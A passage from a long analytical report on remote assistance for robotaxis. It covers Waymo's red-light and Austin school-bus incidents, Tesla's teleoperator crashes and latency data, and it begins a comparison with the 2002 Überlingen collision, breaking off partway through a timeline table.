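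Koopman argues by small steps, and although no single step looks decisive, the first and last cases may still be very different. The move to the call center in particular changes more than Koopman allows. A driver on board sees the approach to the intersection and, after wrongly accelerating, can notice the moped and brake. An operator who answers a question and returns to the pool within seconds can do neither. That seems a good reason to hold the operator to a narrower duty, but it doesn't justify removing the duty entirely, because the operator can still look carefully before clicking "green".

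The thought experiment reduces driving to traffic lights, so it also leaves out collision avoidance, which the San Francisco car had. The operator's command sent that car into the intersection, but the ADS determined when it stopped, so the word "driver" doesn't perfectly fit either of them.

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman has since distinguished six roles, including operator, supervisor and decision-maker, because the choice between "assistant" and "driver" is too crude. The person who clicks "green" fits the decision-maker role best. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman accepts that nobody expects remote assistants to steer cars with a wheel from overseas, but counts deciding whether a light is red as part of driving.

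### The reply that the ADS decides

Koopman's last step understates the companies' answer. The ADS does the driving and can reject advice, and according to Waymo's letter to Markey, it keeps checking a suggestion while carrying it out, in case the scene changes. Operators have neither controls nor a continuous view, so calling them drivers would give them duties they cannot carry out.

The same reader who commented on Koopman's essay argues that if another part of the system tells the ADS that the door is closed, the ADS, not that part, is still responsible for moving off on that information. Waymo can also cite its safety record. It told Markey that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That figure should already include crashes that followed an operator's mistake.

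The San Francisco event supports part of this reply. An operator's wrong command did not make the car hit the moped. The ADS kept monitoring its surroundings and overrode the plan within moments, which a simple remote-controlled car would not have done.

But the ADS could also have refused the command to go, and it went ahead. Either it could not tell the color of the light, in which case its ability to refuse offered little protection against this mistake, or it could tell and followed a wrong instruction anyway. Discussing the company's testimony to the Senate, Koopman makes the related point in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being "in charge" of the driving task doesn't mean performing all of it.

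In 2024, Waymo blamed the red-light incident on an operator's mistake. In 2026, it told Markey that the ADS is responsible for all real-time decisions. Both can be true, but then the ADS also made a mistake when it accepted the operator's command, and "human error" is only part of the explanation.

Suppose that, in the door example, a person carelessly reports that the door is closed. That person isn't the driver, but few people would call them blameless if a passenger got caught. Koopman is likewise right that remote operators owe other people care, even if Waymo is right that they are not drivers. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, notes that the law has not settled what happens when an assistant's bad advice leads to a crash.

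One event cannot show how often the ADS follows wrong guidance. It may have rejected many other false "greens" that nobody outside Waymo heard about. If so, Koopman's assumption that a click practically guarantees movement would be wrong for Waymo. The company could test this in simulation by sending the ADS false answers about signals, and publish the share it rejected.

### Making someone answer for the wrong "green"

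Koopman prefers to hold the manufacturer accountable for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged. In his view, the computer is still at fault if it accepts bad advice from an operator. If it cannot handle a situation, it should hand full responsibility to a qualified human driver and keep the vehicle safe during the transition. Where remote driving isn't feasible, he wants a safety driver in the vehicle.

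He warns against placing the blame mainly on the operators instead. They would need a license, good enough video and real control over the vehicle, and even then they could end up in what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", where a person mainly serves to absorb the blame for a machine's failure. He does want operators to be legally accountable if they are negligent or reckless, but he wants the companies to be accountable for them too, even if the operators work for a contractor.

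Koopman's minimum list for US states includes a license for the type of vehicle, training records with regular skill tests, operators in a specified jurisdiction, and logs that identify the person in each interaction. He also wants states to treat the computer as a kind of driver and hold the manufacturer responsible when it breaches the duty of care. He calls Oklahoma's approach, which makes the computer itself responsible, "laughable", because a computer isn't a legal person and can't be held accountable.

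Not all of this would have helped in San Francisco. Anyone with a license knows what a red light means, so the operator probably lacked a clear view, time or attention. Logs would have let an investigator see the question, the image and the answer. The demand that either the computer or a human be fully in charge is harder to meet. An operator who joins for a few seconds cannot take over a car at a busy intersection, so a car that cannot read the light would have to block the traffic behind it until someone arrived.

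Making the manufacturer responsible avoids that problem. An injured rider would not have to find out whether the remote operator or the software misread the light before deciding whom to sue. Waymo would also have a financial reason to build a second check of the signal, which no operator in the call center can do.

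## The school bus in Austin, Texas, 2026

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The ADS prompted a remote operator to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

More is publicly known about this exchange than about those in Chandler and San Francisco, because federal investigators have published both the question and the operator's answer. The investigators have not yet explained why the operator answered incorrectly.

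### Six vehicles pass the bus

The investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules. The account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, released on March 3, 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The weather was clear. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane for eastbound traffic, and no median, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

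The Waymo came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo. The ADS sent its question, and a fourth car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right before the answer arrived. An operator in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo passed the bus and the car behind it followed, but no vehicles crashed.

Some press reports differ slightly from the NTSB's account. A Reuters article, carried as The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), describes the exchange right after mentioning a second incident on January 14, so readers could easily assign the answer to that day, but the NTSB places the exchange on January 12. The article also says the passing cars prompted the question, while the NTSB gives only the order of events. The headline of School Bus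 Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings, since the NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave an expected duration of 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24. The agency has since added another illegal pass, on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). It was still investigating in November.

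### The passes that came before

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months by then. NHTSA (2025) opened an evaluation on October 17, 2025, after a car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then steered around it, close to students getting off. Later that year Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo about 19 passes that the Austin school district had documented. In one, the car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

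In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. The ADS is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release on August 20 changed how it predicts other road users' behavior. After that, the ADS could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the way. Waymo traced the first known case to September 22 and updated every car between November 5 and November 17.

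According to Waymo, the software could make a car leave a stopped school bus too early without any input from a remote operator, and it had done so in incidents that led to 12 citations. The operator's "No" came eight weeks after the update and can't have caused any of those incidents.

Waymo's explanation doesn't account for all the passes either. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, compared the explanation with the videos and found many videos in which the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. A car that never stopped for a bus can't have moved off too early, and it probably didn't ask anyone for help. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before mid-September, when Waymo broadly deployed the August release, would also need another explanation.

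Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. Waymo reported in a letter of November 5 that the fix was in place, but in a memo of November 20 the Austin district complained of five violations since that letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet, because the rollout continued for 12 days after the letter. But the violations continued in December and January, when every car had the new software. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in all.

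In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Austin's tally, which had already reached 19 by the time of the recall. NHTSA may be counting later incidents, incidents in other cities, or only some of Austin's. Its total would help explain the difference, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from the filing that NHTSA treats that number as confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

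People also disagree about whether these numbers are bad. Austin had issued more than 7,000 such violations to vehicles of all kinds by January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News he was confident that the company's cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman cites a rough analysis in which they did perhaps ten times worse. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered in Austin, but Peña gave only a nationwide figure of "thousands" of encounters a week.

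In the recall, Waymo told NHTSA that the updated ADS no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus "with its red lights flashing and/or the stop arm extended". This rule protects students only if the ADS determines that the lights are flashing or the arm is out. In Austin on January 12, the ADS sent that question to a remote operator, who answered no. If the ADS treated the answer as fact, the new rule would not have applied. The same thing may have happened at the red light in San Francisco.

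### Three meanings of "No"

The ADS's question covered both whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that it wasn't a school bus, that its signals weren't active, or both.

| What is in front of the car | Truthful answer | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| A school bus with active signals | Yes | Stay stopped |
| A school bus with its signals off | No | Proceed slowly, since students may be nearby |
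| Another vehicle with flashing lights, such as a fire engine | No | Depends on the vehicle |
| Neither a school bus nor flashing lights | No | Drive on |

The ADS should behave differently in each of the last three rows, but the operator sends the same word for all of them. A careful operator who sees a fire engine with its lights on cannot tell the ADS to remain cautious.

The ambiguity of "No" may have made the mistake on January 12 easier to make and harder to catch, but it did not cause the mistake by itself, because the truthful answer was "Yes". An operator who has to confirm two things can be wrong about either. If the operator had to confirm each fact separately, the ADS could at least identify which one they disputed. Almost nobody would deny that a large yellow vehicle with "school bus" written on it is a school bus, so a "No" to that question would suggest that the operator was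 looking at the wrong thing.

The other words in the question are also ambiguous. An operator could take "this" to mean the wrong vehicle if several are moving through the picture and the screen does not mark the right one. "Active signals" could mean red lights, a stop arm, or the amber lights that many school buses flash before they stop. An operator may also answer a different question, such as whether the car needs to wait. Someone who wrongly believed that oncoming traffic may pass a bus on a five-lane street could click "No" despite seeing the signals clearly.

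A stale answer is less likely, because the bus's stop arms were out both when the Waymo stopped and when it drove past. The answer could still have been stale if the operator rewound the video and judged the bus by footage from before the arms were extended.

### What experiments suggest about the operator

Research on remote operators has focused more on how they understand a scene than on how often they misjudge it. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues had ten people watch eight driving videos and describe aloud what was happening and what might happen next. The participants moved back and forth between describing and predicting, instead of finishing one before starting the other. This is consistent with an operator answering the question they expect from the car. But the study was small and didn't count wrong answers,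 so it can't show how common that is. The other experiments here used different tasks, so they can show which explanations are plausible but not which one is right.

People often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), with a task modeled on baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools among other overlapping objects on a screen. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers also gave up sooner, often before they could have found one.

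If operators see this question mostly when a bus is parked or its lights are off, they would get used to clicking "No". That depends on when the ADS sends the question. It may handle the clear cases itself and send only the doubtful ones, most of which could well be false alarms. But if it sends the question mainly when buses have stopped for students, operators would get used to clicking "Yes" instead. Waymo could find out which is the case from its logs within a day.

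A school bus in clear daylight is also much easier to find than a tool under a pile of objects. The prevalence effect therefore explains overlooking the bus's lights or stop arm better than it explains overlooking the bus itself.

The operator may also have pressed the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), repeated the search task but let people correct their previous response, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They concluded that people often noticed the target just after giving their habitual answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe disagreed in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), because many misses remained in a harder search that was closer to screening real baggage. The first result is probably the better guide for a scene as simple as the one in Austin. It suggests that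 a simple remedy would be to let the operator take back an answer before the car starts moving.

Waymo's operators answer within seconds on average, and hurry could make any of this worse. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes of 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to place the other cars on a map. Placements improved with longer clips, up to 7 to 12 seconds, while judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

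However, the operator in Austin only had to look at one vehicle and did not need to know the position and speed of every car. The experiment is more relevant to whether the operator had time to understand why the other traffic was moving. The NTSB has reported that one car passed between the question and the answer, but has not published how much time that took.

The operator's view may have been poor. Strobing lights go dark between flashes, so a glance at a frozen or stuttering picture can miss them. The three cars that overtook the bus also passed between it and the Waymo's cameras, but they may have been gone by the time the operator looked. Waymo apparently takes the problem the lights pose for its sensors seriously, because it told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data on light patterns with the school district. The district had lent it a parking lot and seven buses from different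 manufacturers for this work, and Waymo had brought two cars for four hours.

Bad lights would be a weaker explanation for an operator missing the stop arms, which don't flicker out of sight. Poor eyesight is an unlikely cause, since Waymo tests its operators for color blindness and spatial recognition and requires them to hold a driver's license.

### Four drivers who were wrong together

By the time the operator answered, four human drivers had passed the bus. Someone who had just started watching could reasonably have concluded from the moving traffic that there was no need to stop.

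Pedestrians do rely on this kind of cue. Faria, Krause and Krause observed a busy crossing in England for *Collective Behavior in Road Crossing Pedestrians* (2010) and found that a pedestrian was 1.5 to 2.5 times more likely to start crossing if the person next to them had already started. A remote operator risks other people's safety rather than their own, so they may be more or less careful than these pedestrians, but the effect is large enough to take seriously either way.

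The behavior of other traffic could have exposed the operator's mistake in San Francisco, but it was misleading in Austin because many drivers there pass stopped school buses. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that its buses used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and still record about 7,000.

The ADS could treat other traffic stopping as a reason to stay put even when the operator says to go, but it should not treat other traffic moving as a reason to leave. This rule would sometimes keep a Waymo waiting behind a bus that had merely parked, but cars passing the bus could go around the Waymo too with little extra delay.

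The Waymo may also have prompted the driver behind it to pass the bus. That driver had been waiting and went only after the Waymo did, though nobody has published the driver's reasons. A wrong answer to one car can therefore put a second vehicle next to the students, and the ADS's checks have no control over that vehicle.

### Would the operator have deferred to the car?

People who work with automation tend to trust it too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, those students missed it 41 percent of the time, even though their instruments showed it. Students without the aid missed 3 percent.

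This at first makes the wrong answer in Austin seem more puzzling. The car had stopped, and the question mentioned a school bus with active signals. An operator who deferred to the machine would have said "Yes".

But the operator may have read the request differently. The ADS would not need to ask if it had clearly identified a school bus, so the request itself implied doubt. The 3D view next to the camera feeds may have added to that doubt. If it showed a bus without active signals, or just a large vehicle, an operator who trusted it would have answered "No", and the ADS would have received human confirmation of its own mistake. An investigator could settle this with a recording of the operator's screen, if Waymo keeps one.

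### Separate questions and an honest "unsure"

The simplest change is to ask for one fact at a time. The ADS could mark the vehicle on the screen and put three short questions next to it:

- Is the marked vehicle a school bus?
- Are its red lights flashing?
- Is a stop arm out?

If the operator gives three separate answers, the ADS can check them for contradictions, which a single "No" to the combined question would not reveal. For example, an operator who reports an extended stop arm but no flashing lights has probably missed the lights or seen them between flashes, so the car should stay where it is.

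An operator who looks at the wrong vehicle, or who clicks "no" three times out of habit, will still get all three answers wrong. Three questions also take longer than one, but the delay hardly matters here because the Waymo was empty and the vehicles behind it had to stop for the bus anyway.

The operator should also see the evidence that made the car stop. A close-up of the bus that replays the last few seconds would show strobing lights better than a wide live view, though the live view has to stay on the screen too. It would be safer to hide the software's conclusion until the operator has answered, because the operator may otherwise copy it instead of giving an independent opinion.

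Remote operators should have a button for "unsure". The NTSB quotes the question but not the possible answers, so it is unclear whether the operator in Novi had one. Without it, an operator with a blurred picture has to guess, and the ADS can't distinguish a guess from a clear observation.

Adding the button isn't enough, because the wording of the question affects how willing people are to admit that they don't know. For *Eyewitness Testimony: The Influence of the Wording of a Question* (1975), Loftus and Zanni showed students a short film of a car accident, then asked some whether they had seen "a" broken headlight and others whether they had seen "the" broken headlight. The students who heard "the" said "I don't know" less often, and more of them reported things that had not been in the film. The students relied on memory, while an operator has live video, so the effect may be weaker in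 a remote center. Still, "What are the lights on this vehicle doing?" seems safer than a question that already contains an answer.

Operators also need to be able to answer "unsure" without penalty, because they will learn to guess if the company counts that answer as a failure or as lost time. Too many "unsure" answers would make the help pointless, and a company could watch for that by mixing in recorded scenes with known answers. If some of those recordings show buses with active signals, "Yes" is no longer a rare answer, and operators are less likely to fall into the habit that Wolfe and his colleagues describe. The recorded scenes must never delay a real request.

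### What should let the car go

All of these changes make a wrong "No" less likely, but a different rule would also make it less dangerous. Once the ADS detects a possible school bus with active signals, it should move only when there is positive evidence that it is allowed to. A person's failure to see the signals does not count as such evidence.

Positive evidence could be that the ADS detects dark lights and folded arms for several seconds, that the bus drives away, or that the operator identifies the vehicle as something else, such as a parked delivery truck, and the car's sensor data match. None of this could have happened on January 12, because the bus was still loading with its arms out. The operator's "No" would have led to another look or a second operator while the car stayed where it was.

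The companies say their software already ignores dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts this. A requirement for positive evidence would provide a clear test of the claim. An engineer could replay stops like the one in Austin with "No" as the remote operator's answer, and the car should stay put every time.

Cars will sometimes wait unnecessarily, though usually not for long. Koopman points out that the bus won't move until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so a car gains nothing by clearing the way for it earlier. A broken-down bus with its lights stuck on is harder to handle, because it might never meet those conditions. After a few minutes, the request should go to a specialist who can phone the school district or send someone to the scene. How long the car should wait, and how sure it must be before it acts on a "no", can be calculated from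 the consequences of each mistake.

A stopped school bus could also send a warning to approaching vehicles. In October 2026, School Bus Fleet described a HAAS Alert product that does this. A Waymo that received the warning would not need to interpret strobing lights on camera, and a remote operator who missed the lights could not cancel the warning. This only works for buses that carry the equipment, so a Waymo must not treat the absence of a warning as permission to pass.

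The Austin district wanted a cruder solution. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. The demand would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. Koopman thinks Waymo might also have made such events less frequent by using the online apps that track school buses. But the district's demand would have covered the cars that never slowed down, and improving the question put to the operator can't help with those.

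## Crashes while Tesla's remote operators were driving, 2025–2026

In Chandler, San Francisco and Austin, Waymo's operators gave bad advice and the ADS followed it. Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, also lets its remote operators drive the cars in some situations. By November 2026, its crash reports to NHTSA included five collisions during such takeovers. All five were minor, and in each the car hit a stationary object.

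### A fence, a barricade, a stump, an SUV and a dumpster

In July 2025, a Tesla stopped at the side of an Austin street and would not go forward. The safety monitor, a person who rides along to watch the system, asked the remote team for help. An operator took control, sped up, turned left, and drove over the curb into a metal fence. The monitor had minor injuries but was not hospitalized, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

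In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The car had stopped, and the operator drove it straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site, scraping the left front fender and tire. O'Kane (2026) made both crashes public that May in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*. "Teleoperator" is Tesla's word for a remote operator who drives.

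Three more crashes followed that year. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes the other two.

| Date and place | Situation | What the car hit | Speed | Does the report's operator field show "Remote"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Stopped at the side of a street | Metal fence | 8 mph | No |
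| January 2026, Austin | Stopped on a street | Construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026, Houston | Stopped on a dead-end residential road | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Dallas | Stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Austin | In an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph | Yes |

The count of five comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), who went through 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports. It fits press reports on earlier releases of the data, which had two such crashes by May, three by July and five by September. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, which reproduces entries from NHTSA's data, also has a January 2026 Tesla report from Austin that gives a speed of 9 mph, which matches the barricade crash.

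Motorhead writes that a remote human was driving in all five narratives, but the Houston narrative is less clear. Tesla wrote that the car entered a grassy slope while its ADS "was being supported remotely", and that the operator hit the stump while continuing "to recover the vehicle". These words alone don't prove that someone was steering, because Tesla's operators can also send short forward or reverse nudges. Stronger evidence is that Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the field for the type of driver or operator.

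### What the reports hid

For ten months, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell that a remote operator had driven the car into the fence, because Tesla redacted every narrative in its reports on automated vehicles. It was the only company to do so, and it argued that publication would harm it financially. Tesla released 17 narratives in May 2026. They also helped the company by showing that another driver had hit its car in most of the crashes.

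Tesla could have disclosed the first two crashes earlier, when Senator Markey asked about crashes involving remote assistance. Tesla replied on March 26, 2026, after both crashes, but skipped that question and ended with a general statement about trade secrets.

The coded fields are still confusing. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported all five crashes with its automated driving system (ADS) "verified engaged", even though a person was driving. Companies may report the ADS as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, which is the criterion NHTSA's Christopher Wiacek (2026) uses to select crashes in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. "Engaged" could then describe a car that an operator had taken over 10 seconds earlier. A researcher who used this field to count ADS failures would include all five crashes, and searching the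 operator field for remote drivers would miss the first two.

Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is expected, because neither company lets its operators drive, and it doesn't show that their operators' advice is safer. Waymo's report on the red-light incident in San Francisco, for example, didn't mention the operator.

Tesla's crash reports can't be used to work out how often remote interventions go wrong, because they include only crashes and Tesla doesn't publish the total number of takeovers. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but this would be true even if operators had safely helped thousands of cars. The three crashes in the driverless fleet since May would mean that one in ten takeovers went wrong if there were 30 in total, or one in a thousand if there were 3,000.

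### The operator's hand replaces the planner

When a remote operator gives a wrong answer about traffic cones, the answer has to pass through the car's planner, which can still keep the car where it is. A remote driver's steering bypasses the planner, so if the operator turns the wheel too far left, the car goes too far left as soon as the command arrives.

The operator also has to notice the mistake and correct it, usually with less information than a driver on board. A driver feels the tires touch a curb and can lean forward to see past the hood. An operator has the camera picture, and tall grass can hide a stump from both a camera and a driver on board. The Houston car was going 2 mph, so the operator probably had time to stop if they could see the stump.

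Even a careful operator would make some of these mistakes. In Dallas and in the Austin alley, the car had to fit between two large objects, and it is hard to judge a gap of a few inches on a screen. The crashes into the fence and the barricade are harder to understand, since both objects should have been visible. The video may have been poor or delayed, or the operator may have steered the wrong way, but Tesla hasn't explained either crash.

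### What 300 milliseconds costs

Because of latency, the delay on the connection, a remote operator sees the car where it was a moment ago, and the car receives each correction a moment after the operator makes it. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 meters (4.4 feet) during a 300-millisecond delay. At 2 mph it travels less than a foot, and at 0.4 mph about two inches.

The connection causes only part of the delay in braking. Suppose someone steps in front of a car that an operator is driving remotely at 10 mph. The picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator, who needs a second to react, and the brake command takes another 80 milliseconds to reach the car. The car travels about 20 feet before it starts to brake. With a driver on board who had the same reaction time, it would travel about 15 feet.

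Those two network delays are real figures from Motional, which doesn't let its operators drive. Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected latency figures from the companies' letters and later correspondence.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Can operators drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centers, 250 ms from abroad | Not published | No, apart from a 2 mph tool unused outside training |
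| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not published | No |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published | No |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published | Yes, up to 10 mph |

The figures aren't fully comparable, since Waymo's are medians and the others may be means or estimates. Tesla gave no latency figure, which is the most important omission in the table because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose operators drive on public roads. Tesla says it verifies the connection's quality before the car accepts any command, but it doesn't say how much delay it tolerates or what the car does if the connection gets worse halfway through a turn.

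Markey's office claims that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a similar limit for remote assistance. Such a limit would be less useful there, because a car that requests help while stopped stays still until it gets an answer. Other people may move in the meantime, but the ADS can check the scene again with its sensors before it sets off. Waymo gives this difference as its reason for avoiding remote driving, which it calls "far more sensitive to latency".

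Latency can't explain most of Tesla's five crashes, though. It may have contributed to those at 8 and 9 mph, speeds at which a car travels about four feet during a 300-millisecond delay. At 0.4 mph, the car would hardly have moved before the operator saw the result.

### Does the car still brake for obstacles?

A car that brakes by itself for obstacles, as the Waymo in San Francisco did for the moped, doesn't have to wait for the network or the operator.

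Tesla has not disclosed whether its obstacle braking stays active during remote driving. Its letter to Markey describes a "carefully validated safety envelope" for remote actions but doesn't mention obstacles. According to the letter, direct control can begin only when the car is stationary, and the system limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection and the car's health.

The crashes don't show whether automatic braking works while a remote operator is driving. A hidden stump might escape the sensors, and a braking system might ignore contact at 0.4 mph. The fence and barricade crashes are better evidence, because a working system should detect objects of that size at 8 or 9 mph. The braking may have been off, the operator may have been able to override it, it may have failed, or it may have slowed the car without stopping it in time. Theinclusion of "verified engaged" doesn't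 rule out any of these, because thephrase may describe the seconds before the takeover.

Tesla may have a reason to switch the automatic braking off. If a car is stuck because its software has mistaken a plastic bag for a rock, the same software could keep braking for the bag and prevent the operator from driving past it. A safer compromise would be to leave the braking on by default and let the operator override it for one marked object at very low speed, while the car keeps braking for everything else. NHTSA could find out what Tesla does by asking for the brake commands from the last few seconds before the cars hit the fence and the barricade.

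### What a speed cap can and cannot do

Tesla's 10 mph limit is the clearest safeguard in its letter. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it has more than six times as much at 25 mph as at 10 mph. The limit is probably one reason the worst reported outcome is minor injuries to a monitor. It also shortens the distance the car travels during any delay.

But the cap does little to prevent the mistake, since an operator can steer toward a fence as easily at 3 mph as at 9. Going slower gives operators more time to notice visible obstacles, which should help, but three of the five crashes happened at 2 mph or less. These crashes don't show whether slower driving is safer per takeover, because Tesla doesn't publish how many takeovers happen at each speed.

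The speed cap also protects property and people inside the car better than people outside it. At 10 mph, a car can still knock down a pedestrian, and even at walking pace it can run over someone who has fallen. The five crashes don't show that remote driving at low speed is harmless, because it was partly luck that the cars hit a fence, a barricade, a stump, an SUV and a dumpster rather than pedestrians.

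A lower speed limit would make sense near objects. In both of the faster crashes, the operator was driving close to the maximum speed Tesla now allows. At 3 mph, the car that hit the barricade would have carried about one ninth of the energy. However, a slower car takes longer to get out of danger if it has stopped in a lane with fast traffic. Covering 60 feet takes about 20 seconds at 2 mph but only about four at 10 mph.

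Waymo's unused 2 mph tool also restricts where the operator can send the car, because the steering angles are fixed. Waymo built it for high-speed roads, while the Tesla was on a residential dead end, so Electrek overstates the similarity when it says the tool matches the Houston scenario almost exactly. The tool also wouldn't have made the stump visible.

### When is driving from a distance worth the risk?

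Tesla gives a reasonable purpose for remote driving, which is to promptly move a car that "may be in a compromising position" without waiting for first responders or its own field staff. Tesla says operators drive the car remotely only after they have tried everything else.

Templeton made a similar argument in 2021, about the van in Chandler, for allowing remote driving as a rare exception. The argument depends on how dangerous it would be to leave the car where it is. If the car is blocking a busy lane and other drivers are swerving around it, driving it remotely for a short distance at low speed may well be safer, even with some chance of a scraped fender.

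That case is harder to make for the crashes in Tesla's reports. The Houston car was on a dead-end residential road, where waiting for someone to come and drive it away would probably have bothered only a few neighbors. The Dallas car may have been in the way of the concrete mixer, but it was also on a residential street. Before the fence crash, the car had stopped at the side of the street. Successful rescues from more dangerous places would not appear in the crash data, so Tesla could strengthen its case considerably by publishing records of them.

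In the first two crashes, a monitor was in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel, while Motorhead mentions only the front seat. The monitor could perhaps have driven, after changing seats if necessary, with a direct view of the fence or barricade and no network delay. Tesla's stated reason for remote driving, the wait for field staff, doesn't explain why a remote operator drove instead of the monitor.

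A car with nobody on board doesn't have that option, but the operator could draw a short path for the ADS to follow instead of steering. The ADS would still brake and check for obstacles itself, although a path drawn over a hidden stump would still send the car toward it. Direct control makes the most sense when the ADS can't follow any path and the car is stopped somewhere dangerous.

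## The Überlingen collision of 2002: a controller contradicts a collision-avoidance system

In the road cases, outsiders mostly can't tell what the ADS would have done without the operator. Aviation has a much better documented case. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Within seconds of each other, a controller on the ground had told the Tupolev's crew to descend and the collision-avoidance system in their cockpit had told them to climb. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

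### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The system in the cockpit is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which needs no ground equipment. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. TCAS uses the time a reply takes to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and uses its own antenna to determine the direction. Every second, it recalculates how soon the two aircraft will be closest to each other.

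At the height these jets were flying, TCAS issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before that point. Pilots then look for the other aircraft but don't maneuver yet. About 35 seconds before that point, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction usually to climb or descend. The pilot switches off the autopilot and should begin the maneuver within five seconds.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so it got "descend" to keep the two paths from crossing. This coordination is reliable only if both crews follow their instructions.

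### The last 50 seconds

Both jets were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at a right angle, and the distance between them was shrinking at about 800 mph.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
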